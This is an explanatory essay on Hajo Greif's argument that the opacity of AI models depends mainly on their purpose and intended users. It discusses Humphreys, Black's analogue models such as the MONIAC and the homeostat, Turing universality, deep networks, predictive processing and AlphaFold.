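# Hajo Greif on Analogue Models, Universal Machines and Epistemic Transparency in AI

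## Greif's question and the meaning of epistemic opacity

Hajo Greif, a philosopher of computing, asks what people need in order to understand the models that researchers build with artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers call the failure to understand them epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. People often call such a system a "black box", meaning that its inputs and outputs are visible but its workings are not. Greif argues that opacity depends mainly on what people built a model to show, and to whom, and only partly on how complex its algorithms are.

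Greif is a research assistant professor, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Philosophy of Computing* page. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif 2018) compares two early attempts to model the brain: Alan Turing's formal descriptions for a computer to run, and the self-stabilising machine that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, built. *Exploring Minds* (Greif 2019) sorts AI models by whether they resemble their objects materially or only in form, and by whether they follow from a theory or come before one. Greif makes the argument about opacity in the article "Analogue Models and Universal Machines" and in a shorter companion chapter, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates both to 2022.

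Greif opposes two views. On the first, opacity is a technical fault that engineers can repair at the level where it arises, by making the algorithms easier to follow. Much of explainable AI, the search for methods that make AI systems understandable to people, rests on this assumption. On the second, opacity is essential to AI models, and no computational method will remove it. Greif thinks both sides say too little about who is trying to understand the model and how a model relates to the algorithms inside it.

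### Why AI is a science of models

A scientific model is something people study to learn about something else. Greif adopts the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones's definition of a model as an interpretative description of a phenomenon that makes the phenomenon easier to access. In a chemist's ball-and-stick model of a molecule, for example, the angles between the sticks represent the angles between chemical bonds, so a student can use them to learn the molecule's shape. The angles are therefore among the model's epistemically relevant elements, the parts a user must grasp to learn about the target system (here the molecule). The wood is not one of these elements because it doesn't represent anything. Modellers choose the relevant elements deliberately and keep the whole model simple enough for a human mind, so some ignorance about the remaining parts does no harm.

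Greif calls AI a model-based science because it has no general theory from which to derive its models. He starts from David Marr, a pioneer of computational vision research, who distinguished two types of theory in 1977. With a Type 1 theory, researchers know what an algorithm has to compute before they devise it. Fourier analysis is an example, since mathematicians had defined the transform long before anyone programmed a computer to calculate it. Researchers are left with a Type 2 theory when many processes act at once and their interaction is, in Marr's words, "its own simplest description". Marr's example was protein folding.

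Greif places AI mostly in the Type 2 position. Researchers have tried to write axiomatic theories for parts of the field, but none has become a generally accepted theory of AI, so they have to rely on models instead. Greif also says that AI is the first discipline to have algorithms as a core ingredient of its models. This may be why people so easily mistake a question about understanding a model for one about understanding an algorithm.

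All this fits AI used as a research instrument better than AI built as a product, such as a spam filter, which is not meant to explain spam. Greif is aware of the difference and writes about scientific modelling. He notes that opacity is more of an engineering problem for computer scientists and a normative problem where AI may harm citizens.

### Humphreys' definitions

Most of this debate starts from the work of the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who saw little in computer simulation that was new to philosophy. Humphreys answered that one new feature was that people could no longer follow the steps from theory to result. He defined a process as opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. The process is *essentially*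 opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Transparency is the converse of opacity. Greif adopts Humphreys's description of it, from a 2004 book, as the ability to break up what happens between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each acceptable both alone and in combination with the rest. Humphreys had simulations in mind, but the term is now used more widely. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses "Humphreys opacity" for a decision-maker's inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. Greif's agent wants to learn something about the world rather than make a decision, and may need to see quite different parts of the process.

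Greif finds two different conditions in Humphreys' account. In one, an analytic solution exists but a person cannot get through all the steps. His example is the computer-assisted proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, relies on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. A person can understand each check, but there are too many to work through by hand. Greif calls this a problem of computational tractability, meaning how far people can follow a model's algorithms and computations. He does not count this opacity as essential, because people can often reduce it by simplifying the computation or splitting it into parts whose behaviour they can predict.

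Other problems have no analytic solution at all, that is, no general formula that gives the outcome without a calculation of every state on the way. Humphreys' exchange with Frigg and Reiss included a good illustration, a pair of pendulums. An ideal pendulum of length L, released from rest at a small angle θ₀, will at time t be at the angle

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone can put in a time far in the future and read off the answer. Hang a second pendulum from the first and there is no such formula. A computer has to advance the motion in small steps, calculating each from the one before.

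Greif's standard case of this condition is the agent-based simulation, in which a programmer gives many simulated individuals a few simple rules and observes their collective behaviour. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters of two kinds sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even modest preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. As Humphreys observes, the large-scale pattern in such models commonly appears only when somebody runs the simulation. Greif uses the term "essential opacity" only for problems of this sort. Simplifying the program or documenting it better will not provide a general mathematical solution where none exists. Scientists can still test such a model against observations and background knowledge, and trust it on those grounds.

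Humphreys drew the line somewhat differently. He called simulations essentially opaque because most of their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce them, a description that also covers a very long proof. A model can lack a formula without being opaque. Humphreys mentions in a footnote that Schelling's first models were worked out by hand, and someone who moves counters around a board knows every step. The lack of a formula may be temporary, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computer Simulations in Science* allows that some equations may resist analytic solution only in practice, and Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found new functions to solve a model that is now intractable. Opacity of this kind would then depend on what mathematicians have found so far, which is hardly part of anyone's nature.

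So the distinction between the two conditions is sound, but it probably does not also separate essential opacity from ordinary opacity. The board and counters do help Greif in another way, because they show that a person can know every move and still not see why the neighbourhoods divide.

### Opaque to whom

Humphreys defined opacity relative to an agent X, and Greif emphasizes this dependence on the agent. People differ in what they know and in what they want from a model. In Humphreys' example, one reader of a proof counts a step as part of the justification, while another drops it as trivial. Greif says that in many cases there is no common standard for what should count as relevant.

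People also differ in their access to a system. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, survey the current senses of opacity and mention COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. COMPAS is a black box to people without access to the property of the company that owns it, although its documentation suggests that complexity is not the reason. An engineer at the company has access that a defendant in court lacks, and analysing the algorithm alone would not reveal this difference.

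People also share limits on the amount, kind and complexity of information they can take in, and "essential" refers to these limits. Humphreys separated the present "hybrid" situation, in which people and machines do science together, from a fully automated science in which human abilities would no longer determine how research is done. A process that is essentially opaque to humans might still be knowable to an artificial agent. Greif accordingly rejects the idea that essential opacity must hold in all logically possible worlds.

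Greif's own account of essential opacity is looser than Humphreys' definition. He calls opacity essential to the extent that an agent cannot realistically overcome a given set of real-world constraints. Taken literally, that would make COMPAS essentially opaque to a defendant who cannot obtain the code, even though the obstacle is a trade secret and not the defendant's nature. The word "essential" is better reserved for what an agent cannot overcome because of the kind of agent it is. Opacity due to lesser obstacles can then be a matter of degree, as *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* by San Pedro proposes for opacity in general. Greif agrees that transparency comes in degrees, and adds that the degree can vary from one level of a model to another.

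### How a model works and what it represents

Greif complains that the literature often conflates two kinds of opacity, which he distinguishes using terms from the philosopher Florian Boge. As Greif explains them, a model is h-opaque (for "how") to an observer who cannot see how it operates, and w-opaque (for "what") to an observer who cannot see what it represents.

H-opacity and w-opacity often occur together but need not. Users may be able to interpret a model's predictions without understanding its inner workings, and a programmer may trace every operation of a piece of code without knowing what its variables stand for. Scientists can tolerate some h-opacity in parts of a model that do not bear on its purpose. W-opacity is worse, because nobody can use a model to learn about its target without being able to relate the two.

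Boge's own case for keeping them apart concerns deep neural networks, many-layered networks of simple units that adjust the strength of their connections to fit data. He cites two experiments. In one, researchers measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output as training went on. The inputs were patterns of dots that could have stood for almost anything, so the results were only about how the network learned. In the other, particle physicists removed information about particular physical quantities from the data and measured how far a network's performance fell. This showed them which quantities the network had relied on, without looking inside it.

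Greif stretches Boge's terms somewhat. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise Boge's distinction, h-opacity concerns how a network learns and w-opacity concerns what it learns. Boge also thinks that w-opacity is peculiar to deep learning, since in a conventional simulation somebody decides what the model is about before writing any code. Greif applies both terms to models of every kind and argues that computer models in general are prone to w-opacity, because the same computational means can be used to model so many different things. This is a real disagreement, and a good part of Greif's case depends on it.

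"Opacity" has so many senses that it may not name a single problem. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, collected statements on the subject from working scientists and commentators and found them struggling with particular tasks, such as predicting accurately what a model will do. He treats these complaints as symptoms and asks whether Humphreys' notion is the right diagnosis. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is one of several causes of the trouble. Another is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. One can then use "opacity" either as an umbrella term for all the difficulties or for one specific problem that does much to explain them.

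Greif needs the specific use of "opacity". If the word covers every difficulty, the claim that opacity depends mainly on a model's purpose is true of some difficulties and plainly false of others. For example, a scientist who cannot check a result because the computation runs to billions of steps has a problem with complexity, whatever the model is for. But Greif cannot equate opacity with computations that nobody can follow, since opacity would then depend on complexity by definition. His thesis gets its content from a third sense, in which opacity is a person's failure to grasp those elements of a model from which they could learn about its target. Humphreys' definition permits this sense because it leaves open which elements are relevant. Whether the computational steps are relevant varies between models, depending on how their makers meant them to represent the world.

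## Analogue models and universal machines

Greif contrasts two ways of making a model represent a target system. A modeller can build the model from parts whose relations to one another match relations in the target, or write instructions for a general-purpose computer, whose parts stay the same whatever the model is about. Greif draws on the philosopher Max Black's 1962 work on "analogue models" for the first way and on Turing's theory of computation for the second. "Analogue" here means "by analogy", not "continuous rather than digital".

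### Black and Hesse on analogy

An analogue model, in Black's words as Greif quotes them, reproduces in a new medium "the structure or web of relationships in the original". Black had a strict kind of match in mind, an isomorphism. Each relevant element of the model pairs with exactly one element of the target, with none left over on either side, and the pairing preserves the relations among them. If f is the pairing, then for any two elements a and b of the model

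a has relation R to b if and only if f(a) has relation R′ to f(b)

where R′ is the relation in the target that corresponds to R. On a map, R could be "is higher on the page than" and R′ "is north of".

An analogue model matches its original only in the epistemically relevant elements, and users need to know the conventions for selecting those elements before they can read the model. Black therefore called analogue models symbolic representations, even when they look like their originals. But modellers can't select elements arbitrarily, because observers must be able to check the resulting inferences independently. Black thought that analogue models could supply plausible hypotheses but never proofs.

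The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the analogies between a model and its target into positive, negative and neutral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains these terms with the billiard-ball model of a gas. Mass is a positive analogy because balls and molecules both have it, while colour is a negative analogy because only the balls have it. An analogy is neutral as long as nobody knows whether it holds, and Hesse thought that theories develop through neutral analogies. Her example was the ether. Physicists who extended the wave theory of sound to light assumed that light must also have a medium, as sound has air. This neutral analogy gave them predictions to test, though the predictions failed.

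Hesse also distinguished material analogies, which rest on observable similarities, from formal analogies, in which two systems merely satisfy the same mathematics. For example, a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, although they look nothing alike.

### The hydraulic economy and the homeostat

One of Black's examples was the hydraulic model of an economy. Greif takes him to mean the MONIAC, which the engineer and economist Bill Phillips first built with his colleague Walter Newlyn in a Croydon garage in 1949. *The Moniac* (Bissell 2007) describes how coloured water ran through its transparent pipes and tanks. The flows stood for income, taxes, savings, imports and exports, and the tank levels for stocks of money. Floats and pulleys opened and closed the valves, so a change in one tank affected the flows elsewhere, much as a government's budget affects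 spending. The machine could simulate in minutes economic cycles that take years.

The MONIAC was accurate only to within about 4 per cent, and its main value was in teaching. Spectators could watch all the variables change and settle. Bissell doubts that an electronic machine could have shown this as directly, even if it had calculated more accurately.

Phillips had to engineer some of the correspondences. Water leaves an ordinary hole at a rate that grows with the square root of the depth, but he wanted an outflow proportional to the depth. So he gave the plastic tanks tapered slots, whose width at each height was inversely proportional to the square root of that height. The proportionality came from his economics, which fits badly with Greif's claim that such models come before theory. When Phillips demonstrated the machine at the London School of Economics, he first explained the theories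 of the economists Keynes and Robertson and then ran the water to illustrate them.

Ashby's homeostat is a better case of a model that explores. It had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. Depending on the settings of the connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a disturbance or swung further from it. Once a magnet had swung out by about 45 degrees, a switch stepped to a new setting, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches could produce 390,625 combinations, and they kept stepping until the machine reached a stable one. In one trial Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the homeostat went through three settings that failed before the fourth restored its balance.

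The magnets' positions correspond to the quantities an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Ashby thought that animals adapt as the homeostat does, through random changes that continue until one works. Greif traces this idea to Darwin, with the switch corresponding to variation and the environment to natural selection.

Black's definition allows two structures to match even if different causes produce them. Cyberneticians such as Ashby added the hypothesis that model and target share a mechanism, above all feedback, and they built machines partly to state that hypothesis. Later observation had to settle whether the target really works that way. The hypothesis is bolder for the homeostat than for the MONIAC. Gravity moves the MONIAC's water but not money, so the water and the economy can share at most a pattern of feedback.

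### Turing's machine and his letter to Ashby

In 1936 Turing wanted to define exactly what it is to follow a definite method. He began with a person doing sums in, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, a child's exercise book marked off in squares. His imaginary machine has a paper tape and a head that reads, writes and erases one symbol at a time. A finite "table of behaviour" determines each move. Each table defines a different machine, but Turing proved that some machines, called universal machines, can read another machine's table from the tape and do whatever that machine would have done. In modern terms, the table is a program and the universal machine is the computer that runs it.

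Greif reconstructs Turing's account as three conditions:

- *Domain.* The computable functions are exactly those that a person could in principle calculate by an effective method.
- *Effectiveness.* An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that gives the correct result in a finite number of steps.
- *Specification.* The machine has a finite set of symbols, a finite set of states, a rule for passing from one state to the next, and a memory without a fixed limit.

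These conditions don't mention water, magnets or money, so any device that meets the third condition can be used for any problem that meets the first.

In November 1946, Turing was working on the ACE, an early digital computer, and wrote to Ashby that he cared more about modelling the brain than about practical computing. In a passage Greif quotes, Turing said the ACE could "be used as a model of any other machine" once it had suitable instructions in its memory. He therefore advised Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE instead of building a special machine, according to ashby.info, an archive of Ashby's papers. Ashby built the homeostat anyway. According to the Archives Hub summary of a later letter, he told Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate it. The Cybernetics Society has since pointed its readers to a small program that simulates the homeostat.

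The claim that a universal machine can simulate "any other machine" goes further than Turing's 1936 theorem, which is only about Turing machines. A tank of water isn't a Turing machine, so a computer can model it only if somebody finds a computable description that is close enough.

A simulation also leaves out physical effects that nobody thought to program. After Ashby had finished the homeostat, he joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of while building it. The machine lost its balance and then found a new one, which failed when he removed the fibre. A simulation of the homeostat could not have responded to the fibre until somebody wrote it into the program.

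### How computation leaves the target open

Greif's main charge against computer models is underdetermination, meaning that a model's computational elements do not settle what it represents. He distinguishes two forms: what he calls Turing universality, where the same basic operations serve for models of quite different things, and multiple realisability, where quite different sets of operations serve for models of the same thing.

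A small example, not Greif's own, has both. A tank has a scale on its side that shows the water level in litres. Water flows in at 10 litres a minute and flows out through a valve at 0.2 times the level each minute. The level settles where outflow equals inflow, at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 litres. If somebody opens the valve further, so that the outflow is 0.25 times the level, the level sinks to 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 litres. An observer can watch this happen, and could have guessed the direction of the change without arithmetic.

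A program for the first setting needs one line, which the computer repeats for every minute:

new level = old level + 10 − 0.2 × old level

Starting from an empty tank, the values are 10, 18, 24.4 and so on towards 50. The early values are only approximate, because a real tank drains continuously. If a patient receives 10 milligrams of a drug every hour and the body removes a fifth of the amount present, the same line describes the drug in the blood. Turing universality means that someone who sees only the arithmetic cannot tell whether it is about water or medicine.

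A programmer could also drop the repeated step altogether and calculate the level after n minutes from the formula

level = 50 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The two programs' results agree for every whole minute, although the second never computes the intermediate levels, so this is a case of multiple realisability. Even someone who knows that the model is about a tank cannot infer which computation produced the number.

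### Four places to look for the relevant elements

If the target is open in this way, it is unclear which parts of a computer model a user must understand to learn from it. Greif considers four candidates. The algorithms are the obvious one, but they only specify a computation, so a user can follow the line above perfectly and learn nothing about tanks.

Greif uses the Monte Carlo method to show that the mathematical form an algorithm carries out does not reveal the target's mechanism either. In this method, a computer draws many pseudo-random inputs and uses the spread of results to approximate an answer that is hard to get otherwise. Physicists first used it in computer simulations of the ignition of a nuclear bomb, and statisticians and researchers in evolutionary computing have used it since. Nobody concludes from this that the method's targets share a mechanism. The method does not even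 reveal whether a target involves chance. For example, one can estimate π, which is not random, by scattering random points over a square and counting how many fall inside a quarter circle.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of classical AI, regarded both thinking and computing as rule-governed operations on meaningful symbols, and much of the field cared little about the underlying machinery. On this view, the symbols are the relevant elements. But their meaning needs an explanation, and the researchers took it for granted.

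That leaves the hardware and software together, as a physical mechanism. Greif argues that a modeller could have programmed or built the same model differently, even if one might think that a computer with parallel processors resembles a brain more closely than one that does one thing at a time, or that physicists need a quantum computer to model quantum phenomena. The choice of machine therefore needs its own argument, which neither the algorithm nor the mathematics provides.

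The difficulty disappears in two limiting cases. In the first, a digital computer is an analogue model of the human computers of Turing's day, clerks who did long calculations with pencil and paper, following fixed rules. But this covers only a small part of what people do, and the clerks were originally the model for the machine. The second case is the view that everything worth modelling is itself a computation. The algorithm then has a counterpart in the target, but this stretches the word "computation" to cover nearly everything. The theory of predictive processing involves a narrower claim, about the brain alone, which stretches the word less.

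Greif compares the parts of an analogue model to brush strokes in a picture, and computational elements to the letters of an alphabet. A single brush stroke may already stand for an object or a feature, but a letter means nothing alone, and only a reader who already understands the words can work out what it contributes to them.

### Objections

The tank seems to have the same problem as the program, since it fits the drug as well as the water or the money. All three obey the same equation, and Hesse's formal analogies show how common such cases are. Greif considers a related objection, that the parts of an analogue model do not reveal the properties of the whole either. He answers that a modeller chooses those parts expecting them to represent something, whereas nobody chooses an algorithm or a computer architecture for that reason.

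This answer is right about the tank, but it makes the match of structure less important than Greif's use of Black suggests. Money is the target because Phillips chose it. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, gives reasons to go further. He accepts that isomorphism is a common means of representing things but denies that representation consists in it. For instance, an isomorphism holds in both directions, yet the British economy does not represent the MONIAC. Inaccurate models are also a problem for the isomorphism view, because they still represent their targets. The only versions of the view that survive his objections are those that give up defining representation without mentioning what scientists intend.

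In a 2006 reply listed on PhilArchive, Andreas Bartels defends a structural account that uses homomorphisms, mappings that preserve relations but may send many elements to one. Homomorphism suits the MONIAC better than strict isomorphism does, since one pipe represents the spending of millions of households. Greif can accept most of this. He already says that purpose and convention determine which correspondences count, so he needs isomorphism only to describe how some good models work.

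Ordinary computer programs are a bigger difficulty for him. Somebody who writes a simulation of a tank has a variable for the level and a number for the valve, and chose both of them to represent something. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives linear regression as an example:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

Here y might be people's weight and x₁ their height, while the coefficient β₁ is the difference in weight that goes with each extra centimetre. Nearly every variable corresponds to something in the target, so the model comes close to elementwise representation, in which every variable, relation and parameter does. Duede contrasts it with lattice gas models, in which physicists represent a flowing fluid by points on a grid that change in discrete steps. These models can reproduce the large-scale flow, but the grid does not show the fluid's real make-up.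 Both kinds of model run on the same universal machines, so universality cannot explain the difference between them.

Greif could correctly reply that variable names are only for human readers, and that the computer would do the same if the programmer changed "level" to "x7". But the water would also do the same if Phillips had taken the labels off his tanks. Greif would be comparing the wrong levels. Bits and elementary operations are like letters, but so are the molecules in the tank. A program's variables should be compared with the tank itself, and at that level both modellers make choices. Black's definition also allows an analogue model to be a process, and a running simulation is a process.

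Universality, then, seems mostly harmless once a competent person has written and documented a program. But the physical material no longer helps to prevent errors. A tank cannot hold a negative amount of water, and water that leaves one tank has to go somewhere. A program will compute a negative level, or lose half the money between two lines of code, unless the programmer prevents it. Users of a computer model also depend more on documentation, because they cannot see where the water goes by looking at the machine.

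Opacity from universality is also different from opacity due to the lack of an analytic solution, and Greif is not always careful to distinguish them. In the article he says that opacity is "essential" only where no analytic solution exists, but in the chapter he attributes essential opacity to universality. Either can occur without the other. The tank program has a simple formula, but its arithmetic doesn't determine what the program models. A simulation of the double pendulum has no such formula, yet anyone who reads the code can see that two of its variables are the angles of the rods. The MONIAC resembles the pendulum simulation in this respect. Phillips pointed out that the relationships he fed into it did not need an analytic form, since the machine could work from any curve he could draw.

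Greif's argument from universality is therefore strongest where no programmer decided what the variables stand for. In a deep neural network, the programmer chooses the inputs, the outputs and the arrangement of the units, and training determines almost everything in between.

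## Deep neural networks and predictive processing compared

Greif tests his argument on two approaches that use artificial neural networks. Engineers mostly build deep neural networks (DNNs) to perform tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Predictive processing (PP) is a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. Greif argues that PP models are easier to understand than DNNs because their makers want them to explain something.

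### De Regt's criterion of intelligibility

Greif takes his standard of comparison from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. In a 2017 book, de Regt called a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that heat speeds up the molecules in a gas can tell that the pressure in a sealed can will rise in a fire. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is using it, since a trained physicist can foresee consequences that a beginner can't.

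De Regt treats models as one way to make an existing theory intelligible. AI researchers often have no theory to start from, so Greif substitutes the model for the theory. The tank with a valve meets this modified criterion because an observer can foresee whether its level will rise or fall.

Computer models don't automatically meet the criterion of epistemic transparency, and Greif thinks modellers can respond in three ways. They can drop the criterion and accept any model with useful results. They can model the algorithms to make them easier to follow, as explainable AI does. Or they can build a model whose characteristic behaviour users can foresee, as with Black's analogue models. In Greif's view, the makers of deep neural networks generally drop the criterion, while predictive processing researchers try to build models that meet it.

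### How DNNs depart from the brain

Each unit in a DNN multiplies its inputs by connection strengths called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The design goes back to simple models of nerve cells, and in the 1980s researchers known as connectionists used such networks to model the mind.

Greif lists several ways in which DNNs have moved away from modelling the brain. They have many more layers than older networks or, he says, any known brain. Engineers connect units only to small areas of the next layer, give different units different jobs, and add methods to stop a network from learning accidental features of its training data. They also train the network by backpropagation, which sends corrections backwards through the layers in a way that real nerve cells probably do not. This would be a defect in a model of the brain, but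 it doesn't matter if the network is only meant to sort photographs. In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja quote a standard textbook as saying that "one should not view deep learning as an attempt to simulate the brain".

Local connections are on Greif's list, but the idea came from biology. Kunihiko Fukushima took it from studies of the visual cortex when he designed an ancestor of today's image networks in 1980. Greif's point about purpose matters more. He calls DNNs indifferent to explanation because engineers want to get as much as possible out of the available computing power and sometimes knowingly accept that people will learn little from the result. Users can then relate the network to the world only by interpreting its outputs, if at all.

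### How predictive processing works

Suppose the brain predicts a brightness of 10 and the eyes deliver 12. The prediction error is 12 − 10 = 2. If the brain adds half of the error to its prediction, the new prediction is 10 + 1 = 11. If the input stays at 12, the next error is 1 and the next prediction 11.5. In general,

new prediction = old prediction + k × (input − old prediction)

where k is the weight of the error, here one half. Many versions of PP treat the brain as a Bayesian machine, which weighs evidence by its reliability. In those versions k is smaller when the input is unreliable, for instance in fog. A person can therefore foresee, without any arithmetic, that predictions will change more slowly in fog than in clear air.

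In the full theory, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below it, and mainly the errors travel upwards. Greif compares this with image compression, where a file records a pixel only if it differs from what the neighbouring pixels suggest. PP researchers claim that the predictions and errors in their models have real counterparts in the brain.

PP and deep learning use related networks, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contributed to both. As with the tank and the drug, the arithmetic alone does not determine what is being modelled. Businesses use the formula above, called "exponential smoothing", to forecast sales. It becomes a model of the brain only when somebody proposes that the brain contains a prediction, an error and a weight.

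Greif's comparison is a little unfair to DNNs, though, because he compares the general principles of PP with trained networks. The principles of deep learning are simple too. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call the training procedure transparent and point out that students often program it in a first course. They locate the opacity in the trained network. A large PP network trained on millions of images would probably be similarly opaque. Its users would know that a certain unit carried an error, but not necessarily what the error was about.

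### Evidence on predictive processing

In 2022 Greif conceded that nobody had independently verified predictive processing models, though he thought they were more biologically plausible than deep neural networks. Experiments have since found that brains respond to surprise, but often not in the way the simple calculation suggests.

In *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, Furutachi and colleagues (2024) recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. An unexpected image made cells there respond more strongly, especially those most selective for that image. The extra activity amplified the signal for the image itself (the 12 in the example) rather than representing the difference between the image and what the mouse had expected (the 2).

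*Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex* (Westerberg et al., 2024) separates surprise from change. The researchers accustomed mice and monkeys to sequences in which a different image followed three identical ones, so that the change was expected and a fourth identical image was surprising. Predictive coding, the best-known account of how the brain might implement PP, implies that this surprise should produce error signals in early visual areas. The researchers found little sign of these signals there, and the responses to surprise appeared mainly in higher areas.

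Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) report a similar split in the wider literature in their review, *Predictive coding: a more cognitive process than we thought?* Brain-imaging studies tended to find prediction errors in sensory areas, as the theory implies, whereas studies that recorded individual neurons tended to find them in the prefrontal cortex. Bastos also worked on the experiment with mice and monkeys, so the review is not wholly independent.

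This evidence counts against some of the correspondences that make PP models attractive to Greif, though it doesn't refute the general idea that brains predict. A model can be intelligible and false, and the calculation would be just as easy to follow if no brain cell ever computed an error. Greif can accept this, since Black said that analogue models supply hypotheses and never proofs. Intelligibility gives nobody a reason to believe a model, but it did help the experimenters, because the model assigns errors to particular places in the brain and they could look there.

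### Can people learn from an opaque network?

Greif concludes that DNNs are not designed for scientific explanation and that scientists cannot recruit them for it as they do more traditional models. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is more optimistic. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence that connects a model to the phenomenon. She compares three DNNs that she regards as equally opaque:

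- One network uses medical records to predict diseases such as schizophrenia. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link to the causes of disease is uncertain.
- Another network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is much stronger.
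- The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time, and the figure for women was 83 per cent. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

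If the three networks are equally opaque but people can learn different amounts from them, opacity can't explain the difference. Sullivan agrees with Greif that complexity is not the main problem, but she disagrees about the remedy. She thinks researchers can supply the missing link afterwards, from outside the model, even if its makers never intended it to explain anything.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replies that strong evidence for a link may show only that a network tracks correlations. A weather simulation contains the equations of fluid motion, so scientists know it includes laws that help explain a storm. With an ordinary DNN, they know only that some function maps today's data to tomorrow's. The network may contain an explanation, but they typically can't tell. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, likewise thinks Sullivan has misidentified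 the obstacle. Jensen argues that such models are grounded in data, and that the obstacle is that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies they find.

The melanoma network, for example, can help a doctor see why a mole needs a biopsy, but it doesn't explain how the cancer produces the mole's appearance. Sullivan's evidence makes a network trustworthy for more purposes than Greif allows, but it doesn't make the network the kind of model he wants.

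Beisbart also discusses a network that comes closer, which Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. But they had arranged the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The network is also a good example of what Greif means by purpose, because the researchers chose what parts of it would represent before they trained it.

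### When opacity does no harm

Scientists can also use a network's output as a hint and justify the final result by other means. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot, its signature, from geometric properties. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so the signature and the geometric properties were probably related. The researchers found that three of the geometric quantities mattered most, and mathematicians used them to formulate a conjecture. They then found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it. The network is not part of the proof, so its opacity cannot weaken the result.

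Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would occur much better than the existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against 0.583, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, later matched the network's score with a model with only two adjustable parameters. So the discovery may not have needed a deep network, but Duede's point about justification still holds.

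Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts have understood an AI's proof of the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. This does not test Greif's claim, because a proof is not a model of an empirical phenomenon.

Scientists cannot always check a model's output independently. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, a conference abstract, describes cases in which they need theoretical assumptions about a field to interpret the output of a model that is supposed to give them insight into that same field. They have no neutral way to interpret the output, especially in exploratory research, where there is little theory to guide them.

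In cancer genomics, the same model's opacity matters for explaining cancer but is harmless for classifying tumours, much as Greif's argument would lead one to expect. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) writes that molecular biologists want mechanistic explanations, which describe the relevant parts and how they work together. People can grasp such an explanation only if it has fairly few parts, but machine-learning models tend to perform better with more features. Ratti concludes that biologists can't turn the best models into mechanistic explanations. Biologists can still use these models to sort tumours into molecular types, because they can check the classes against clinical and laboratory measurements.

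### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is a harder case, because scientists often treat its outputs as findings. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids, and in 2020 it was far more accurate than earlier systems. Marr had used protein folding as his example of a problem without a simple theory, and AlphaFold did not provide one. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, the network combines geometry with evolutionary information but does not explicitly derive structures from a compact theory of folding.

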